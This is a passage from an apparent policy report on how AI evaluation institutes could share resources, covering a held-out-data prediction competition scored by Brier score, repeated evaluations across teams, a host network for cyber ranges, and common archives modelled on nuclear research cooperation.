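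Stanford AIMS already does something similar in *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*. Teams submit programs that estimate the chance that an AI system answered a question correctly. The organisers run the programs against answers they have never released, so teams can use the secret data without seeing them. The organisers score the programs with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, so lower is better. A prediction of 80% scores 0.04 if the answer was right and 0.64 if it was wrong.

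Institutes could also give the same open-weight model and the same tasks to several teams, to measure how much the results depend on the evaluator. South Korea began this work in the third exercise by repeating the tests with different settings. It found that the setting for randomness made no significant difference and that larger models generally did better.

**A network of hosts** looks like the best arrangement for cyber ranges and secure test environments. If the nuclear record is a guide, members should sign one agreement on secrecy, costs and data, and then add tests by a quick vote, as FIDES-II's board can. Each host would build ranges suited to its own expertise. A steady supply of new ranges would matter more than how long any one range lasts. If each of the ten members opened one a year, the network would have a new range about every five weeks, although some members probably lack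 the specialists to do this.

Unlike Halden's partners, the members would also have to pay staff between tests. If an AI institute lost the people who build its test ranges to better-paid jobs, it could not replace them quickly.

**Common ownership** suits resources that stay useful for years. It could make sense for power-grid hardware, or for an archive of human baselines and test records that every member can use. An archive like the NEA Data Bank would also cost much less than a laboratory. The fixed costs and slow decisions of the European Union's nuclear laboratories would poorly suit tests that go out of date in months.
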